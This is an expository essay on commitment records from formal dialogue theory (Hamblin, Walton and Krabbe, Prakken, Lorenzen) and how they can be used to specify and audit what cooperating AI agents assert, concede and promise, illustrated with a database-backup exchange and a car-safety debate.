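# Commitment records in dialogue: specifying and auditing what several AI agents owe one another

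## What a commitment record is and where the idea comes from

A commitment record lists, for each participant in a dialogue, what that participant has asserted, conceded or promised. Fixed rules update the list after every utterance. Philosophers developed the idea around 1970 to study argument, and computer scientists took it up in the 1990s for programs that argue and negotiate with one another. A commitment record is useful to anyone who has to hold several AI agents to what they told each other.

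Suppose two agents are preparing to move a company's customer database to a new server. One made last night's backup, and the other will carry out the move. They exchange four lines.

| Line | Move | Backup agent's commitments | Migration agent's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The backup agent claims that the backup is complete | backup complete | none |
| 2 | The migration agent asks why | backup complete | none |
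| 3 | The backup agent gives a reason: the log shows no errors | backup complete; log shows no errors | none |
| 4 | The migration agent concedes that the log shows no errors | backup complete; log shows no errors | log shows no errors (conceded) |

After line 4, the migration agent has granted the premise but not the conclusion. If data goes missing next week and somebody recalls that "both agents agreed the backup was fine", the last row of the table is enough to show that they are wrong.

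### The basic terms

A commitment is a position or promise to which a participant is publicly bound, whatever the participant privately believes. A participant's commitment store is the public set of its commitments, updated as the dialogue proceeds. The two right-hand columns of the table are commitment stores. A move is an utterance of a recognised type, such as claim, challenge, concede, retract or promise. The protocol is the set of rules that determine which moves a participant may make at each point in the dialogue, and an effect rule determines how a move changes the stores. Some moves leave every store unchanged, as the challenge in line 2 does under the usual rules.

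Henry Prakken, a Dutch researcher on argumentation and law, formalized these notions mathematically in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (2006). He treats the protocol as a function P that takes the dialogue so far, and any background knowledge the participants must respect, and returns the set of moves they may make next. The dialogue ends when that set is empty. A second function, Cₐ, takes a dialogue d and returns participant a's commitment store. Prakken requires that the store after a move m depend only on m and on the commitments just before it, so if Cₐ(d) = Cₐ(d′), then Cₐ(d, m) = Cₐ(d′, m).

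The condition makes the software easier to write, because a program needs only the current stores and the new utterance to update the stores. The protocol is harder to apply, because P takes the whole dialogue as its input. Whether a reply is allowed may depend on a question asked twenty lines earlier.

The word "conceded" in the table's last cell also carries weight. A participant who asserts something must defend it if challenged. A participant who concedes something need not defend it, though others may use the concession against its maker. Prakken explains that a store has to keep the two apart wherever the protocol lets participants challenge anything in each other's stores. Without the label, the backup agent could turn round and demand that the migration agent prove the log is clean. ("Must defend" is a little strong, as Prakken himself points out. Some protocols let a participant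 ignore or postpone a challenge, and strictly speaking the only duty is to make an allowed move when one's turn comes.)

### Why a commitment is not a belief

None of these definitions depends on what a participant thinks. Prakken's example is an accused person who publicly maintains his innocence while knowing that he is guilty. His store contains his claim of innocence but not his knowledge of his guilt.

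Walton and Johnson (2011), in their *Editors' Introduction* to a journal issue on the philosopher Charles Hamblin, define a commitment as a proposition that an agent has gone on record as accepting. They contrast this with the belief-desire-intention model of rationality, in which an agent updates its private beliefs and uses them to justify its claims. They also admit that attempts to distinguish precisely between commitment and belief have failed, which they attribute to the lack of an agreed definition of belief. This is mostly not a problem for commitment records, because the rules for updating them don't require a definition of belief.

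The question "Have you stopped cheating on your tax returns?" illustrates the distinction. Logic textbooks traditionally class it as a fallacy, but Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, argues that this depends on what the respondent has already conceded. If she admitted under cross-examination that she used to cheat, the question is reasonable. If she didn't, she can object that the questioner should first ask whether she ever did. We can tell which case applies by reading back through the exchange, without knowing what anyone believes about her taxes.

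Prakken says a protocol has a public semantics when the set of legal moves never depends on what the participants believe. An outside auditor with the transcript and the rules can then rebuild every commitment store and check every move against the protocol.

Some designers instead based the rules for assertion on an agent's private beliefs. In the dialogue systems that Simon Parsons, Michael Wooldridge and Leila Amgoud built in the early 2000s, each agent adopts an attitude towards assertion and must stick to it. A "confident" agent may assert anything for which it can construct an argument from its beliefs. A "thoughtful" agent may assert only what it can support with an argument that stands up to the counterarguments available to it. These standards are sensible, but nobody outside the agent can tell whether it met them. For that reason Prakken, in *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*,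 suggests that the attitudes belong to an agent's strategy and should stay out of the protocol. His advice looks even better for agents built on language models, because an auditor would have to establish what the model believes before ruling on any move.

However, the record doesn't show whether a speaker is sincere or whether a claim is true. In the running example of Prakken's 2006 review, Paul claims that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga counters with newspaper reports of airbags expanding without cause. Paul disputes the reliability of newspapers, Olga brings up the car's high maximum speed, and Paul retracts his claim. Prakken calls a dialogue pure persuasion when the participants' points of view and commitments alone decide the outcome. Under that rule, the dialogue ends with Paul's retraction and Olga wins, although they haven't settled whether the car is safe. In other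 systems, the commitment stores don't decide the outcome at all. For example, a court can convict a suspect who maintains his innocence to the end.

Walton is more concerned with unstated commitments. His example is a conservative think tank, the Heritage Foundation, which proposed a vast expansion of national health care. Critics held it to the principle that government should not provide services that the private sector can provide. They expected any conservative to accept this principle, whether or not the Foundation had ever stated it. Walton therefore divides a commitment store into a "light side" of explicit commitments and a "dark side" of commitments that the other party can only surmise. In his formal games, if a player denies a commitment that is on its dark side, the commitment moves to the light side, where the opponent can use it. He was partly responding to a gap in Hamblin's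 game, in which a participant could answer "no commitment" to every question indefinitely.

The penalty works only if somebody holds the hidden list, and then the players can no longer check each other's moves from the transcript. This is a serious drawback for a record that outsiders are meant to audit. Walton also mentions a simpler remedy, asking the other party directly whether it holds the commitment. The answer is a move like any other, and it goes into the store.

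### Claims and promises

The four lines about the backup contain only claims, reasons and concessions. Agents that work together also make promises to each other, and a promise is a different kind of entry. *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (Singh, 2008) distinguishes these two kinds of commitment in multi-agent systems, software in which several agents interact. A dialectical commitment is a commitment to something being the case, such as "if the interest rate has fallen, the bond yield has gone up". A practical commitment is a commitment to bring something about, such as "if you pay, I will deliver the goods". The party bound by a practical commitment is the debtor, and the party it is owed to is the creditor.

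The wording often doesn't show which of the two a speaker has made. Singh's example is a stock quote, which may be a report of the price or an offer to sell at that price. A dealer who misreports a price can withdraw the report with some embarrassment, but if the quote was an offer and a buyer accepts it, the dealer owes the buyer shares.

A dialectical commitment is easier to confuse with a practical one when it concerns the future. According to Singh, a dialectical commitment is a claim staked now, even if it is about the future, whereas a practical commitment concerns something the debtor is to do or bring about later. Suppose the backup agent adds that a second backup will finish by midnight. If this is a forecast, it goes into the agent's store as another claim to defend or retract. If it is a promise, it makes the backup agent a debtor and the migration agent its creditor, and only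 a finished backup, not an argument, can discharge it.

### Where the idea comes from

Rule-governed disputation is much older than the commitment store. Medieval logicians practised an exercise called the Obligation game, which course notes from McMaster University trace to the question-and-answer conversations in Plato's dialogues. The modern subject starts with Charles Hamblin (1922–1985), who taught philosophy in Sydney and also wrote one of the first computer languages.

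Hamblin (1970), in *Fallacies*, addressed a neglected problem in logic. Textbooks listed fallacies such as begging the question, in which an argument assumes what it sets out to prove, but formal logic could not explain what was wrong with them. A circular argument, for example, can be valid. In a chapter titled "Formal Dialectic", Hamblin widened logic to include the dialogue in which somebody puts the argument forward. *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical' (2010)* quotes his definition of a dialectical system: "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues". Some of its rules govern what a speaker may say, given what has been said before. Others maintain the commitment stores, which record what each speaker is committed to at each turn. Begging the question then breaks a rule of the dialogue, and the breach can be located in a transcript.

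Jim Mackenzie, who joined Hamblin's seminar in 1968, argues in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About* (2011) that readers tend to mistake the book's aim. He says Hamblin really wanted to rebuild questions of logic as questions about dialogue, and fallacies were only the illustration. On this reading, the main theoretical job of the stores was to define what a statement is. A sentence counts as a statement or a question because of its place in the system of rules, not its grammatical form. Anyone who has to sort the free text of AI agents into moves therefore can't rely on grammatical form alone.

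Hamblin's paper "Mathematical Models of Dialogue" followed in 1971. As Mackenzie describes it, the paper starts from the set of all possible dialogues and defines the legal ones step by step, by specifying which utterances can follow a legal dialogue of a given length and keep it legal. This makes the rule that questions need answers precise. If one participant asks whether p is the case, the dialogue stays legal only if the next utterance comes from somebody else and is "p", "it is not the case that p" or "I'm not sure that p". Hamblin also showed how to work in reverse, using only the set of legal dialogues to identify which expressions in it were statements, questions or retractions, though only for very small artificial systems. None of this relied on belief, which Mackenzie connects to the two philosophers who shaped Hamblin, his teacher Karl Popper and the later Ludwig Wittgenstein,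 neither of whom wanted to build on that notion.

Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz had meanwhile used dialogue for a different purpose, to define "and", "or" and "if". In their dialogue logic, a proponent defends a formula against an opponent, and the formula follows logically if the proponent has a winning strategy. Prakken stresses in his history that these two players are not agents with a disagreement to resolve, and that they offer no substantive reasons for their claims.

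In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Walton and Krabbe combined the strict Lorenzen tradition with Hamblin's more permissive one and asked when a speaker may take back a commitment. They used a classification of six dialogue types that Walton had introduced in 1984. Persuasion aims to resolve a difference of opinion, and negotiation aims to resolve a conflict of interest. Information seeking transfers information from one party to another. Deliberation ends in a decision about what to do, inquiry aims at shared knowledge, and a quarrel is the verbal substitute for a fight.

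The type of dialogue matters because it changes what an entry in the store means. Walton writes that a commitment in a negotiation is a sacrifice of goods or services, made to get a comparable one from the other side. In an inquiry, the participants build each result on earlier ones, so the rules generally do not allow retraction. A conversation can also change type partway through. Two agents haggling over a price may start to argue about whether the goods work, and for that stretch they are in a persuasion dialogue. If the record does not note the change, anyone relying on it will apply the wrong rules to part of the transcript.

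Computer scientists took up these systems from the early 1990s, for tutoring programs, for models of legal procedure and, later in the decade, for software agents that negotiate. One legal example, Thomas Gordon's Pleadings Game, used the moves of two parties to work out which issues they still disputed and a court would therefore have to decide. Work on promises between agents had a separate origin in computing, in what Singh in 1991 called "social" commitments, those of one agent to another. Some computer scientists have since dated the start of all formal argumentation to the early 1990s. Walton and Johnson say that is about twenty years too late and, judging by Hamblin's two publications, they are right.

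Computing did not produce a standard for commitment records. Prakken describes the formal study of dialogue as a variety of individual systems with few general frameworks, so anyone who builds a commitment record today has to choose its rules.

The choices come in a fairly natural order. The moves and their effects are first, because without them there is nothing to write in a store. The logic comes next and determines what else a participant is bound to after conceding a few things, and when it may back out. Promises then need their own entries, each with a debtor and a creditor. Adding a third participant creates new problems, such as who may cancel a promise that several parties rely on. Translating free text into moves comes after all these choices, because the translator needs to know the categories. The audit uses the translated record, and no one can assign responsibility for an unmet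 obligation until the audit is done.

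## Setting the permitted moves and what each does to the record

In his 2006 review, Prakken divides the task of specifying moves and their effects into parts, and he uses the same division to describe work as different as Mackenzie's system and Gordon's Pleadings Game.

### The parts of a dialogue system

A dialogue system needs two languages. The topic language contains the propositions under discussion, such as "the backup is complete", and their negations. The communication language contains the moves. Each move combines a type of utterance with a proposition, such as claiming that the backup is complete or asking why it is complete. Only sentences of the topic language go into a commitment store.

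Participants take roles relative to a topic. A proponent holds that it is true, an opponent doubts it without necessarily holding that it is false, and anyone else is a neutral third party. The dialogue may also have a context, a fixed and consistent set of propositions that nobody may dispute. Prakken's examples are the relevant laws in a legal dispute and the description of a system in a dialogue about a diagnosis. For the backup and migration agents, it might be the company's backup policy. The dialogue system also needs a logic, which determines what follows from what.

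The effect rules and the protocol are the core of the system. Prakken finds it useful to distinguish turn-taking and termination within the protocol. A turn-taking function returns the participant or participants who may speak next, and termination conditions specify when no legal move is left. Outcome rules determine the dialogue's result, which in persuasion is a set of winners and losers. No participant can both win and lose on the same topic, and a winner must not have changed its point of view.

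*Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, Prakken's revised version of the review, also allows for an "anytime" outcome, which the rules define even for unfinished dialogues. This is useful for software agents because their conversations can stop when one of them crashes or runs out of budget, and without an anytime outcome the record of such a conversation has no result.

### Moves, effects and replies

Six moves recur throughout the literature under various names. In the table, φ is a proposition, S is a set of propositions offered as reasons, and ψ is any member of S. Cₛ(d) is the speaker's store after dialogue d, and Cₛ(d, m) is the same store after the further move m. The sign ∪ adds entries and − removes them.

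| Move | What the speaker does | Cₛ(d, m) | Typical replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim φ | asserts φ | Cₛ(d) ∪ {φ} | why φ; claim not-φ; concede φ |
| why φ | challenges φ and asks for reasons | Cₛ(d) | φ since S; retract φ |
| concede φ | admits φ | Cₛ(d) ∪ {φ} | none |
| retract φ | declares no commitment to φ | Cₛ(d) − {φ} | none |
| φ since S | gives S as reasons for φ | at least Cₛ(d) ∪ S | why ψ; concede ψ; a counterargument |
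| question φ | asks for the hearer's opinion on φ | no rule listed | claim φ; claim not-φ; retract φ |

These moves change only the speaker's store. Prakken lists no effect for a question, so presumably it changes nothing. A retraction also changes nothing if φ was never in the speaker's store, as can happen when a participant answers a question about φ with "I'm not committed to that". Counting retractions can therefore overstate changes of mind unless the auditor first checks that φ was in the store.

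The words "at least" in the row for "since" leave open how much the move adds to the record. The minimal rule adds only the reasons. Walton and Krabbe also add the conditional "if S then φ", because their system accepts arguments with unstated steps and holds the speaker to the missing step. Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, adds the conclusion φ, because a speaker can attack someone else's argument with one whose conclusion the speaker may never have claimed separately.

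### The car-safety dialogue, move by move

The table applies the rules to Prakken's running example, using the minimal rule for "since" and marking concessions with (c). In the table, "report" stands for "newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause", "unreliable" for "newspapers are unreliable on technology", and "fast" for "the car has a very high maximum speed".

| Move | Paul's store | Olga's store |
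|---|---|---|
| P1: claim safe | safe | empty |
| O2: why safe | safe | empty |
| P3: safe since airbag | safe, airbag | empty |
| O4: concede airbag | safe, airbag | airbag (c) |
| O5: claim not safe | safe, airbag | airbag (c), not safe |
| P6: why not safe | safe, airbag | airbag (c), not safe |
| O7: not safe since report | safe, airbag | airbag (c), not safe, report |
| P8: concede report | safe, airbag, report (c) | airbag (c), not safe, report |
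| P9: the report proves nothing, since unreliable | safe, airbag, report (c), unreliable | airbag (c), not safe, report |
| O10: not safe since fast | safe, airbag, report (c), unreliable | airbag (c), not safe, report, fast |
| P11: retract safe | airbag, report (c), unreliable | airbag (c), not safe, report, fast |

At P8 Paul admits that the newspapers carried the story. He does not admit that airbags explode, and the topic language needs separate sentences for the two or the record will misstate his position. P9 is what logicians call an undercutting argument. It leaves Olga's premise alone and denies that the premise supports her conclusion. (A rebutting argument, such as O10, supports the opposite conclusion instead.)

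In the last row, Paul has dropped the claim that his car is safe, but he hasn't conceded that it is unsafe. He also remains committed to the claim that it has an airbag, though he only made that claim to support the one he dropped.

Under Walton and Krabbe's rule for "since", Paul's store would still contain "if airbag then safe" after P11. Together with "airbag", this implies the claim he has just retracted, so a builder who adopts their rule also needs a policy on what counts as a successful retraction. Under the minimal rule, if Olga had skipped O5 and gone straight to her newspaper argument, "not safe" would never have entered her store, although she was arguing for it. Agents that write free text will often argue for a counterclaim without stating it first, so Prakken's 2005 rule is probably the best default.

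### What a speaker is obliged to do

On Prakken's strict reading, when Olga asks why the car is safe, Paul's only dialectical obligation is to make an allowed move. It is natural to say that he must give a reason or withdraw, the two replies in the table, but some protocols also allow points of order. Under those, he might object, for example, that Olga must show that his claim is unwarranted.

Under the strict reading, an auditor who finds an unanswered "why" in a transcript has found a breach only if the protocol ruled out every move the speaker made instead. A builder who wants agents to defend or retract their claims therefore has to write that duty into the protocol, with a deadline. Walton and Krabbe's rule does this by requiring at least one argument in the challenged party's next move.

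Hamblin's own rule was looser and allowed three replies to "Why A?", as Walton (2011) explains in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*. The respondent may assert A, declare no commitment to A, or state some B together with "if B then A". Walton distinguishes this rule from the usual burden of proof because only the third reply is an argument. The other two make sense when the question concerns something the respondent never said, but taken literally, the rule also lets a respondent meet every challenge by repeating the claim.

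Some claims shouldn't need a defence. Robert Brandom gives the examples "There have been black dogs" and "I have ten fingers". Walton has the participants agree at the start on a set of common knowledge, which they can't retract later. In his basic system, a speaker doesn't have to argue for anything in this set, and in a stricter version nobody may even challenge what is in it. The set serves much the same purpose as Prakken's context. Without something like it, one agent can keep another busy indefinitely by asking for proof of obvious claims.

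Walton tests his system on a dispute about a garden rake. Alfred alleges that Bob stole it from Kathy. Dana denies this and asks for proof. Alfred replies that Bob took the rake from Kathy's yard and that Mary saw him do it. Dana objects that Mary has lied in the past. Alfred leaves the objection unanswered and asks Dana to prove that Bob did not steal the rake. Dana wins the exchange by arguing that Bob has a bill of sale for it.

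Walton distinguishes the global burden of proof, which the parties set at the outset and which determines who has won at the end, from the local burden, which arises whenever somebody challenges a particular claim. Dana claimed that Bob was innocent, so Alfred was entitled to ask for reasons. But this doesn't relieve Alfred of his global burden, and Walton suggests that fairness might require a higher standard of proof from him because theft is a serious allegation. Whether Alfred was allowed to leave the objection about Mary unanswered depends on whether the protocol lets him postpone a reply.

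Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, whom Walton discusses, doubt that persuasion needs local burdens of proof. A speaker who leaves a claim unsupported is less likely to persuade anyone, a risk they place outside the rules of the dialogue. Walton accepts that this is a fair question about persuasion, where both sides have plenty of incentive to argue well. But he thinks a burden of proof is fundamental to an inquiry, which aims to settle a matter so firmly that nobody needs to reopen it. Reports between agents doing shared work are closer to inquiry than to persuasion. The backup agent may have no stake in persuading the migration agent, so it has little incentive to support its claims unless a rule requires it.

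Prakken's 2005 framework falls between the strict and the loose reading. Suppose the proponent claims p and the opponent asks why. The proponent hasn't broken any rule yet, but it is now losing. If it answers "p since q", it is winning again, and the opponent has to find a new attack. The protocol can therefore let speakers choose when to answer, while anyone reading the transcript can see that an unanswered challenge counts against the speaker who was challenged.

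### One move or several, now or later

Protocols also differ in how many moves they allow per turn. Olga makes two moves in her second turn, conceding the airbag and then claiming that the car isn't safe. Prakken's reconstruction of the dialogue in Mackenzie's system, which allows one move per turn, leaves out the concessions. That is a serious loss for a commitment record, because the other side can later rely on concessions. Allowing only one move per turn saves time and makes it obvious what each utterance answers. But language models tend to write whole paragraphs, so a record of their conversations will usually have to accept several moves per turn.

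The protocol designer must also choose whether a participant may reply more than once to the same move. In O10, Olga attacks Paul's airbag argument a second time, after her newspaper argument ran into trouble. If she had been allowed only one reply, Paul's claim would have survived because she picked the weaker objection first. Prakken accepts that a one-reply limit may be appropriate when time is short, but shows that it can also be unfair in a less obvious way. Suppose the proponent makes argument A, the opponent attacks it with B, and the proponent answers B with C. Together, the premises of A and C may support a new argument D against A. The opponent has already used its reply to A, so it can never make argument D, even though D follows from what the proponent has said.

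Participants may also want to delay a reply. Olga never answers Paul's point about unreliable newspapers, and once she has a better argument she doesn't need to. Walton and Krabbe's system forbids this by requiring a response in the next turn to every premise, including unstated ones. Olga would have to take a position on "if airbag then safe". If she conceded it, she would have to concede Paul's whole claim, and if she challenged it, Paul would need an argument that he doesn't give in the original dialogue. The strict rule makes an audit easy because any missing response is a breach. If the protocol allows delay, the auditor needs another way to tell a postponed answer from an evasion, such as a deadline or a test of whether the answer still matters.

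Postponement and multiple replies let a participant stall. Even without them, an opponent can ask "why p?", then "why q?" when told that p holds because of q, and so on without end. Prakken suggests limiting this with a fixed context, or with a third party who can make the challenger argue against the claim. He expects people to show some restraint, but warned in 2005 that software with programmed self-interest will explore every possibility to avoid losing, so its designers may have to write down conventions that human debaters leave unspoken.

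The remaining choice is whether to store assertions and concessions separately. In an example from Walton and Krabbe's system, a player called White concedes a proposition that Black has asserted, then uses it as a premise in an argument. White has to defend the proposition only after the second move. Black, who is still committed to it, must retract it before challenging it. A single store couldn't represent White's shift from conceding the proposition to having to defend it.

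Builders do not need separate stores if they attach the duty to defend a statement to the move that introduced it instead of to its entry in the store. In the table of replies, "why" can answer a claim or a reason but not a concession, so nobody can demand a defence of something a speaker merely granted. This works as long as the transcript stays with the store. If agents pass the store on as a summary, they have to include labels showing which kind of move produced each entry.

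### Silence as consent, or attack and surrender

Mackenzie's 1979 system is one of the most cited in the field. But Prakken says that its rules for commitments are quite unusual and that most work claiming to build on it uses only some of its moves.

Mackenzie wanted to capture the principle that silence implies consent. When one party claims φ, both become committed to φ, and the hearer can get out of this commitment only by challenging φ. If the speaker offers φ as a reason for ψ, both also become committed to "if φ then ψ". In the car example, Olga asks why the car is safe, and Paul replies that it has an airbag. Olga's store now contains "airbag" and "if airbag then safe", which together imply the claim she was questioning, even though she has said neither.

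A challenge commits the hearer to the challenged proposition and puts the challenge itself, "why φ", in the challenger's store. Mackenzie used the "why φ" entries to block circular arguments, since a speaker may not claim anything that the hearer's store lists as under challenge. If Wilma claims p, Bob asks why, Wilma answers q and Bob asks why again, Wilma can't answer with p. A party can also demand a resolution when the other's commitments are plainly inconsistent, or when the other challenges something that its own commitments plainly imply.

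Treating silence as consent suits AI agents poorly. An agent may fail to reply because it never processed the message or because the message fell outside its task, but the record would still bind it. The problem gets worse as the number of listeners grows. The rule does make participants raise objections early, and it matches ordinary conversation, where people often treat what nobody disputes as settled.

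Mackenzie's protocol also does little to keep a conversation on topic. In an example from Prakken, the rules allow Wilma to claim p, Bob to claim q, Wilma to ask about r, Bob to claim not-r, and then Wilma to retract s. Mackenzie defined neither an outcome nor an end to the dialogue, so his rules give no way to determine whether such an exchange has made progress.

In Prakken's 2005 framework, every move after the first has a target, which is an earlier move by the other party. The move must either attack its target, as challenges and arguments do, or surrender to it, as concessions and retractions do. Each move carries an identifier, the speaker's name, its content and the identifier of its target. A short program could check the basic rules that apply to every protocol in the framework. Speakers must wait their turn, may not answer themselves or give the same answer twice to the same move,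 and may not take back a surrender.

Every reply has a target, so the dialogue forms a tree, and each attacking move in it is either "in" or "out". A move is in if the other side has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is out. Otherwise it is out. The proponent is ahead whenever the opening claim is in. Conceding a premise doesn't surrender the whole argument, because the argument may still be open to attack in other ways.

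In the 2005 version of the car dialogue, Olga attacks directly with counterarguments, and the lead changes with each attack. Paul is ahead after he mentions the airbag. Olga's newspaper argument puts her ahead, then Paul replies that newspapers are unreliable, which makes her argument out and restores his lead. Olga then raises the car's speed. Nothing answers that argument, so it is in. This makes the airbag argument out and Olga's original "why" in, so Paul's claim is already out when he retracts it.

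The same device can keep a dialogue focused. Under Prakken's stricter protocol, an attack is legal only if it changes the status of the opening move, and the turn passes as soon as the speaker takes the lead, so every turn consists of any number of surrenders followed by at most one attack. Participants can still return to earlier points or postpone a reply, as long as the move they make bears on the result.

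Prakken also proves that, under certain conditions, the status of the opening move agrees with the underlying logic, meaning that the proponent is ahead exactly when the premises that survived challenge justify the opening claim. The dialogue must be finite and contain no surrenders, and the participants must have made every relevant argument that the premises in the dialogue allow. Agents will often fail to meet the last condition, so a proponent may be ahead simply because the opponent missed an argument.

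One of the framework's two drawbacks for a commitment record is that each reply concerns only the move it answers, while commitments hold for the whole dialogue. If a speaker uses s to support two points and retracts it when challenged on one, the store no longer contains s. The argument for the other point still depends on s, however, and the protocol even allows the speaker to defend it there. Prakken suggests adding a rule that a speaker may support a proposition only while committed to it. Builders who combine a reply tree with commitment stores should probably adopt this rule.

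The other drawback is that the framework has no place for questions whose purpose emerges only later. In Prakken's example, a witness says that the suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, and whether the day fell in the summer holiday. After the witness says yes to both, the prosecutor asks whether all students are away in summer. The framework excludes the first two questions because they neither attack nor surrender to any earlier move. Mackenzie's system handles them easily because it allows free-standing questions. An auditor who wants to question agents in this way needs a question move with no target.

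Prakken's structure is the better starting point for agents that mostly make and dispute claims. Its rules don't commit agents to anything for staying silent, and they make clear which challenges are still open.

### Rules that depend on private beliefs

Unlike the rules so far, which refer only to what participants have said, the assertion attitudes of Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud refer to what participants believe. In addition to the confident and thoughtful agents, they define a careful agent, which may assert a proposition if it has an argument for it and no stronger argument for the opposite. Three matching attitudes govern when an agent may accept another agent's claim. Under their protocol, an agent that hears a claim must concede it if its acceptance attitude allows. Otherwise, it must claim the opposite if its assertion attitude allows, and it may challenge the claim only if it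 can do neither.

Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, replays the car dialogue under this protocol. Paul opens by claiming that the car is safe. Olga is careful about what she claims, applies the matching standard to what she accepts, and reasons only from her own beliefs and commitments. She believes the newspaper reports, so she can construct an argument that the car is unsafe, and her only legal reply is to claim that it is unsafe. If she had no beliefs about cars, her only legal reply would be "why?". An auditor who reads "why?" in the transcript therefore can't tell whether Olga followed the protocol, even knowing which attitudes she was supposed to have.

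Defenders of such rules want a protocol to make agents reason well as well as talk coherently. Under these rules, dialogues are short and certain to end. Parsons and Peter McBurney also proved, for one such protocol, that if both parties finish committed to the topic, their combined beliefs support it. A protocol that ignores beliefs can't offer that guarantee by itself. However, Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud showed that the guarantee fails for another of their protocols of this type.

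The drawback is a very rigid conversation. In Prakken's replays, at most one side gets to develop its arguments. In one variant, the agents also reason from each other's commitments, and Olga has to concede at once because Paul's bare assertion counts as an argument for itself and her own argument is no stronger. The two then agree that the car is safe, although their combined beliefs don't justify it.

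The proofs also assume that the agents obey their attitudes. That was reasonable when the programmer wrote each agent's beliefs as an explicit list and could inspect it, but a language model has no such list.

A builder can get part of the benefit without using private beliefs. Prakken notes that, in general, a dialogue is certain to end only if arguments must take their premises from either the participants' beliefs or the shared context, which is public. If the backup agent may support its claims only with entries from the server logs and the company's written policy, the chain of "why?" questions must end, and an auditor with the same files can check every premise.

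## Working out what a concession implies and when it can be withdrawn

In the exchange about the backup, the migration agent conceded that the log shows no errors (p). Suppose it also concedes that if p is true, the backup is complete (q). Its store now contains p and "if p then q", but the agent has never asserted q. Whoever builds the record has to decide whether the agent is committed to q anyway.

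### Three answers

The simplest policy commits a speaker only to what it has said. Every entry in the store then points to an utterance, so an auditor can rebuild the store without working out what the utterances imply. Krabbe (1999) explains in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* that a participant in one of Hamblin's systems can even be committed to both S and not-S until the other party demands a resolution, and must then give up one of them. The simplest policy is easy to abuse, because an agent can grant every premise of an argument and decline the conclusion without breaking a rule.

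A second policy adds immediate consequences, meaning those that take one obvious step. Mackenzie's rule about what a party's commitments plainly imply works roughly like this. But suppose the store contains p, "if p then q" and "if q then r", so that q is one step away and r is two. Adding q to the store puts r one step away, so r is added next, and for chains like this the policy becomes the same as the third one, which adds every consequence. If q is left out, the agent can reject r until somebody shows it that r follows by way of q, and an evasive agent will demand every step each time.

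The third policy commits a speaker to everything that follows from what it has said. Logicians call this set the closure of the store. Snaith (2013), in *Argument revision and its role in dialogue*, uses closed stores, so a participant who holds p and "if p then q" also holds q. No program can write out a closure in full, because p alone implies "p or r", "p or s" and so on without end. The program has to store only what the speaker actually said and work out consequences when asked. Contradictions are a worse problem, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. If the migration agent holds p and carelessly says "not p", it is committed to everything. Even without a contradiction, an opponent can collect harmless-looking concessions over a long conversation and then produce a consequence that the agent had no practical chance of foreseeing.

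A rule from Walton and Krabbe avoids much of this. As Krabbe states it, a participant who concedes all the premises of an argument, including the unstated ones, must also concede the conclusion. The rule applies only after somebody has put the argument forward. The migration agent becomes committed to q when the backup agent says "q, since p", and the auditor can point to the two concessions and to the argument that joined them. This is probably the best option for AI agents' commitment records.

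### What it costs to check

A program can use the same method to check whether a store implies q and whether a store is consistent, because a store implies q exactly when adding "not q" makes it inconsistent.

In propositional logic, which builds sentences from atomic statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if", the obvious way to check a store for consistency is a truth table. A store with n atomic statements needs 2ⁿ rows, so thirty statements need more than a billion. Other methods are usually much faster, and modern solvers handle many very large cases quickly. But Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that the consistency problem is NP-complete. No known method for such problems is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Implication is just as hard to check. If the language also has "all" and "some" without restriction, no program can answer every question about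 what follows from what.

The problem is easy when the store contains only Horn clauses. A Horn clause is a plain fact ("a"), a rule with atomic conditions and one atomic conclusion ("if a and b, then c"), or a prohibition ("not both a and b"). To find what follows, the program starts with the facts, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions all hold, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The store is inconsistent if the resulting facts and conclusions include every atom in some prohibition. Each rule needs to be applied at most once, so with good bookkeeping the running time grows in proportion to the length of the store.

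A language restricted to Horn clauses can express less. It excludes "The backup is on server A or server B" and "if the first copy did not finish, the second one did". A builder who wants to apply full closure after every utterance should probably accept this limit. A builder who only needs to check particular arguments as they are made can use the richer language, since a single argument is usually short.

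### Making the other side extract the consequence

Instead of computing what follows from a concession, the builder can require whoever claims a consequence to get the other party to concede it, one move at a time. Lorenzen and Lorenz's dialogue logic provides rules for this, giving each logical word a way to attack a statement that contains it and a way to defend that statement.

| Statement | Attack | Defence |
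|---|---|---|
| A and B | The attacker asks for the left or the right part | The defender states that part |
| A or B | The attacker asks which | The defender chooses A or B and states it |
| if A then B | The attacker concedes A | The defender states B |
| not A | The attacker concedes A | None |
| every x is F | The attacker names an object, t | The defender states that t is F |
| some x is F | The attacker asks which | The defender names an object, t, and states that t is F |

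Under another rule, the proponent may assert an atomic statement only after the opponent has conceded it. Without this rule, the proponent could win by asserting whatever it needed. A player with no legal move on its turn loses.

The game for "if a and b, then a" takes five moves.

| Move | Player | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Proponent | Claims "if a and b, then a" |
| 1 | Opponent | Attacks by conceding "a and b" |
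| 2 | Proponent | Asks for the left part of "a and b" |
| 3 | Opponent | States a |
| 4 | Proponent | States a, which answers the attack in move 1 |

After move 1 the proponent cannot yet say a, because the opponent has conceded only the conjunction. With move 2 the proponent gets the opponent to concede the atomic statement a itself. After move 4 the opponent has nothing left to attack. It never had a choice that could have changed the result, so the proponent has a winning strategy, which makes the formula logically valid.

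When the proponent claims "if a or b, then a", the opponent concedes "a or b", the proponent asks which, and the opponent chooses b. The proponent cannot state a and loses. If a careless opponent had chosen a, the proponent would have won, so an auditor shouldn't treat one win as proof. Krabbe's *Dialogue Logic Restituted* describes a similar gap. If the claim is "A and B" and the opponent asks only for A, the proponent can win without defending B.

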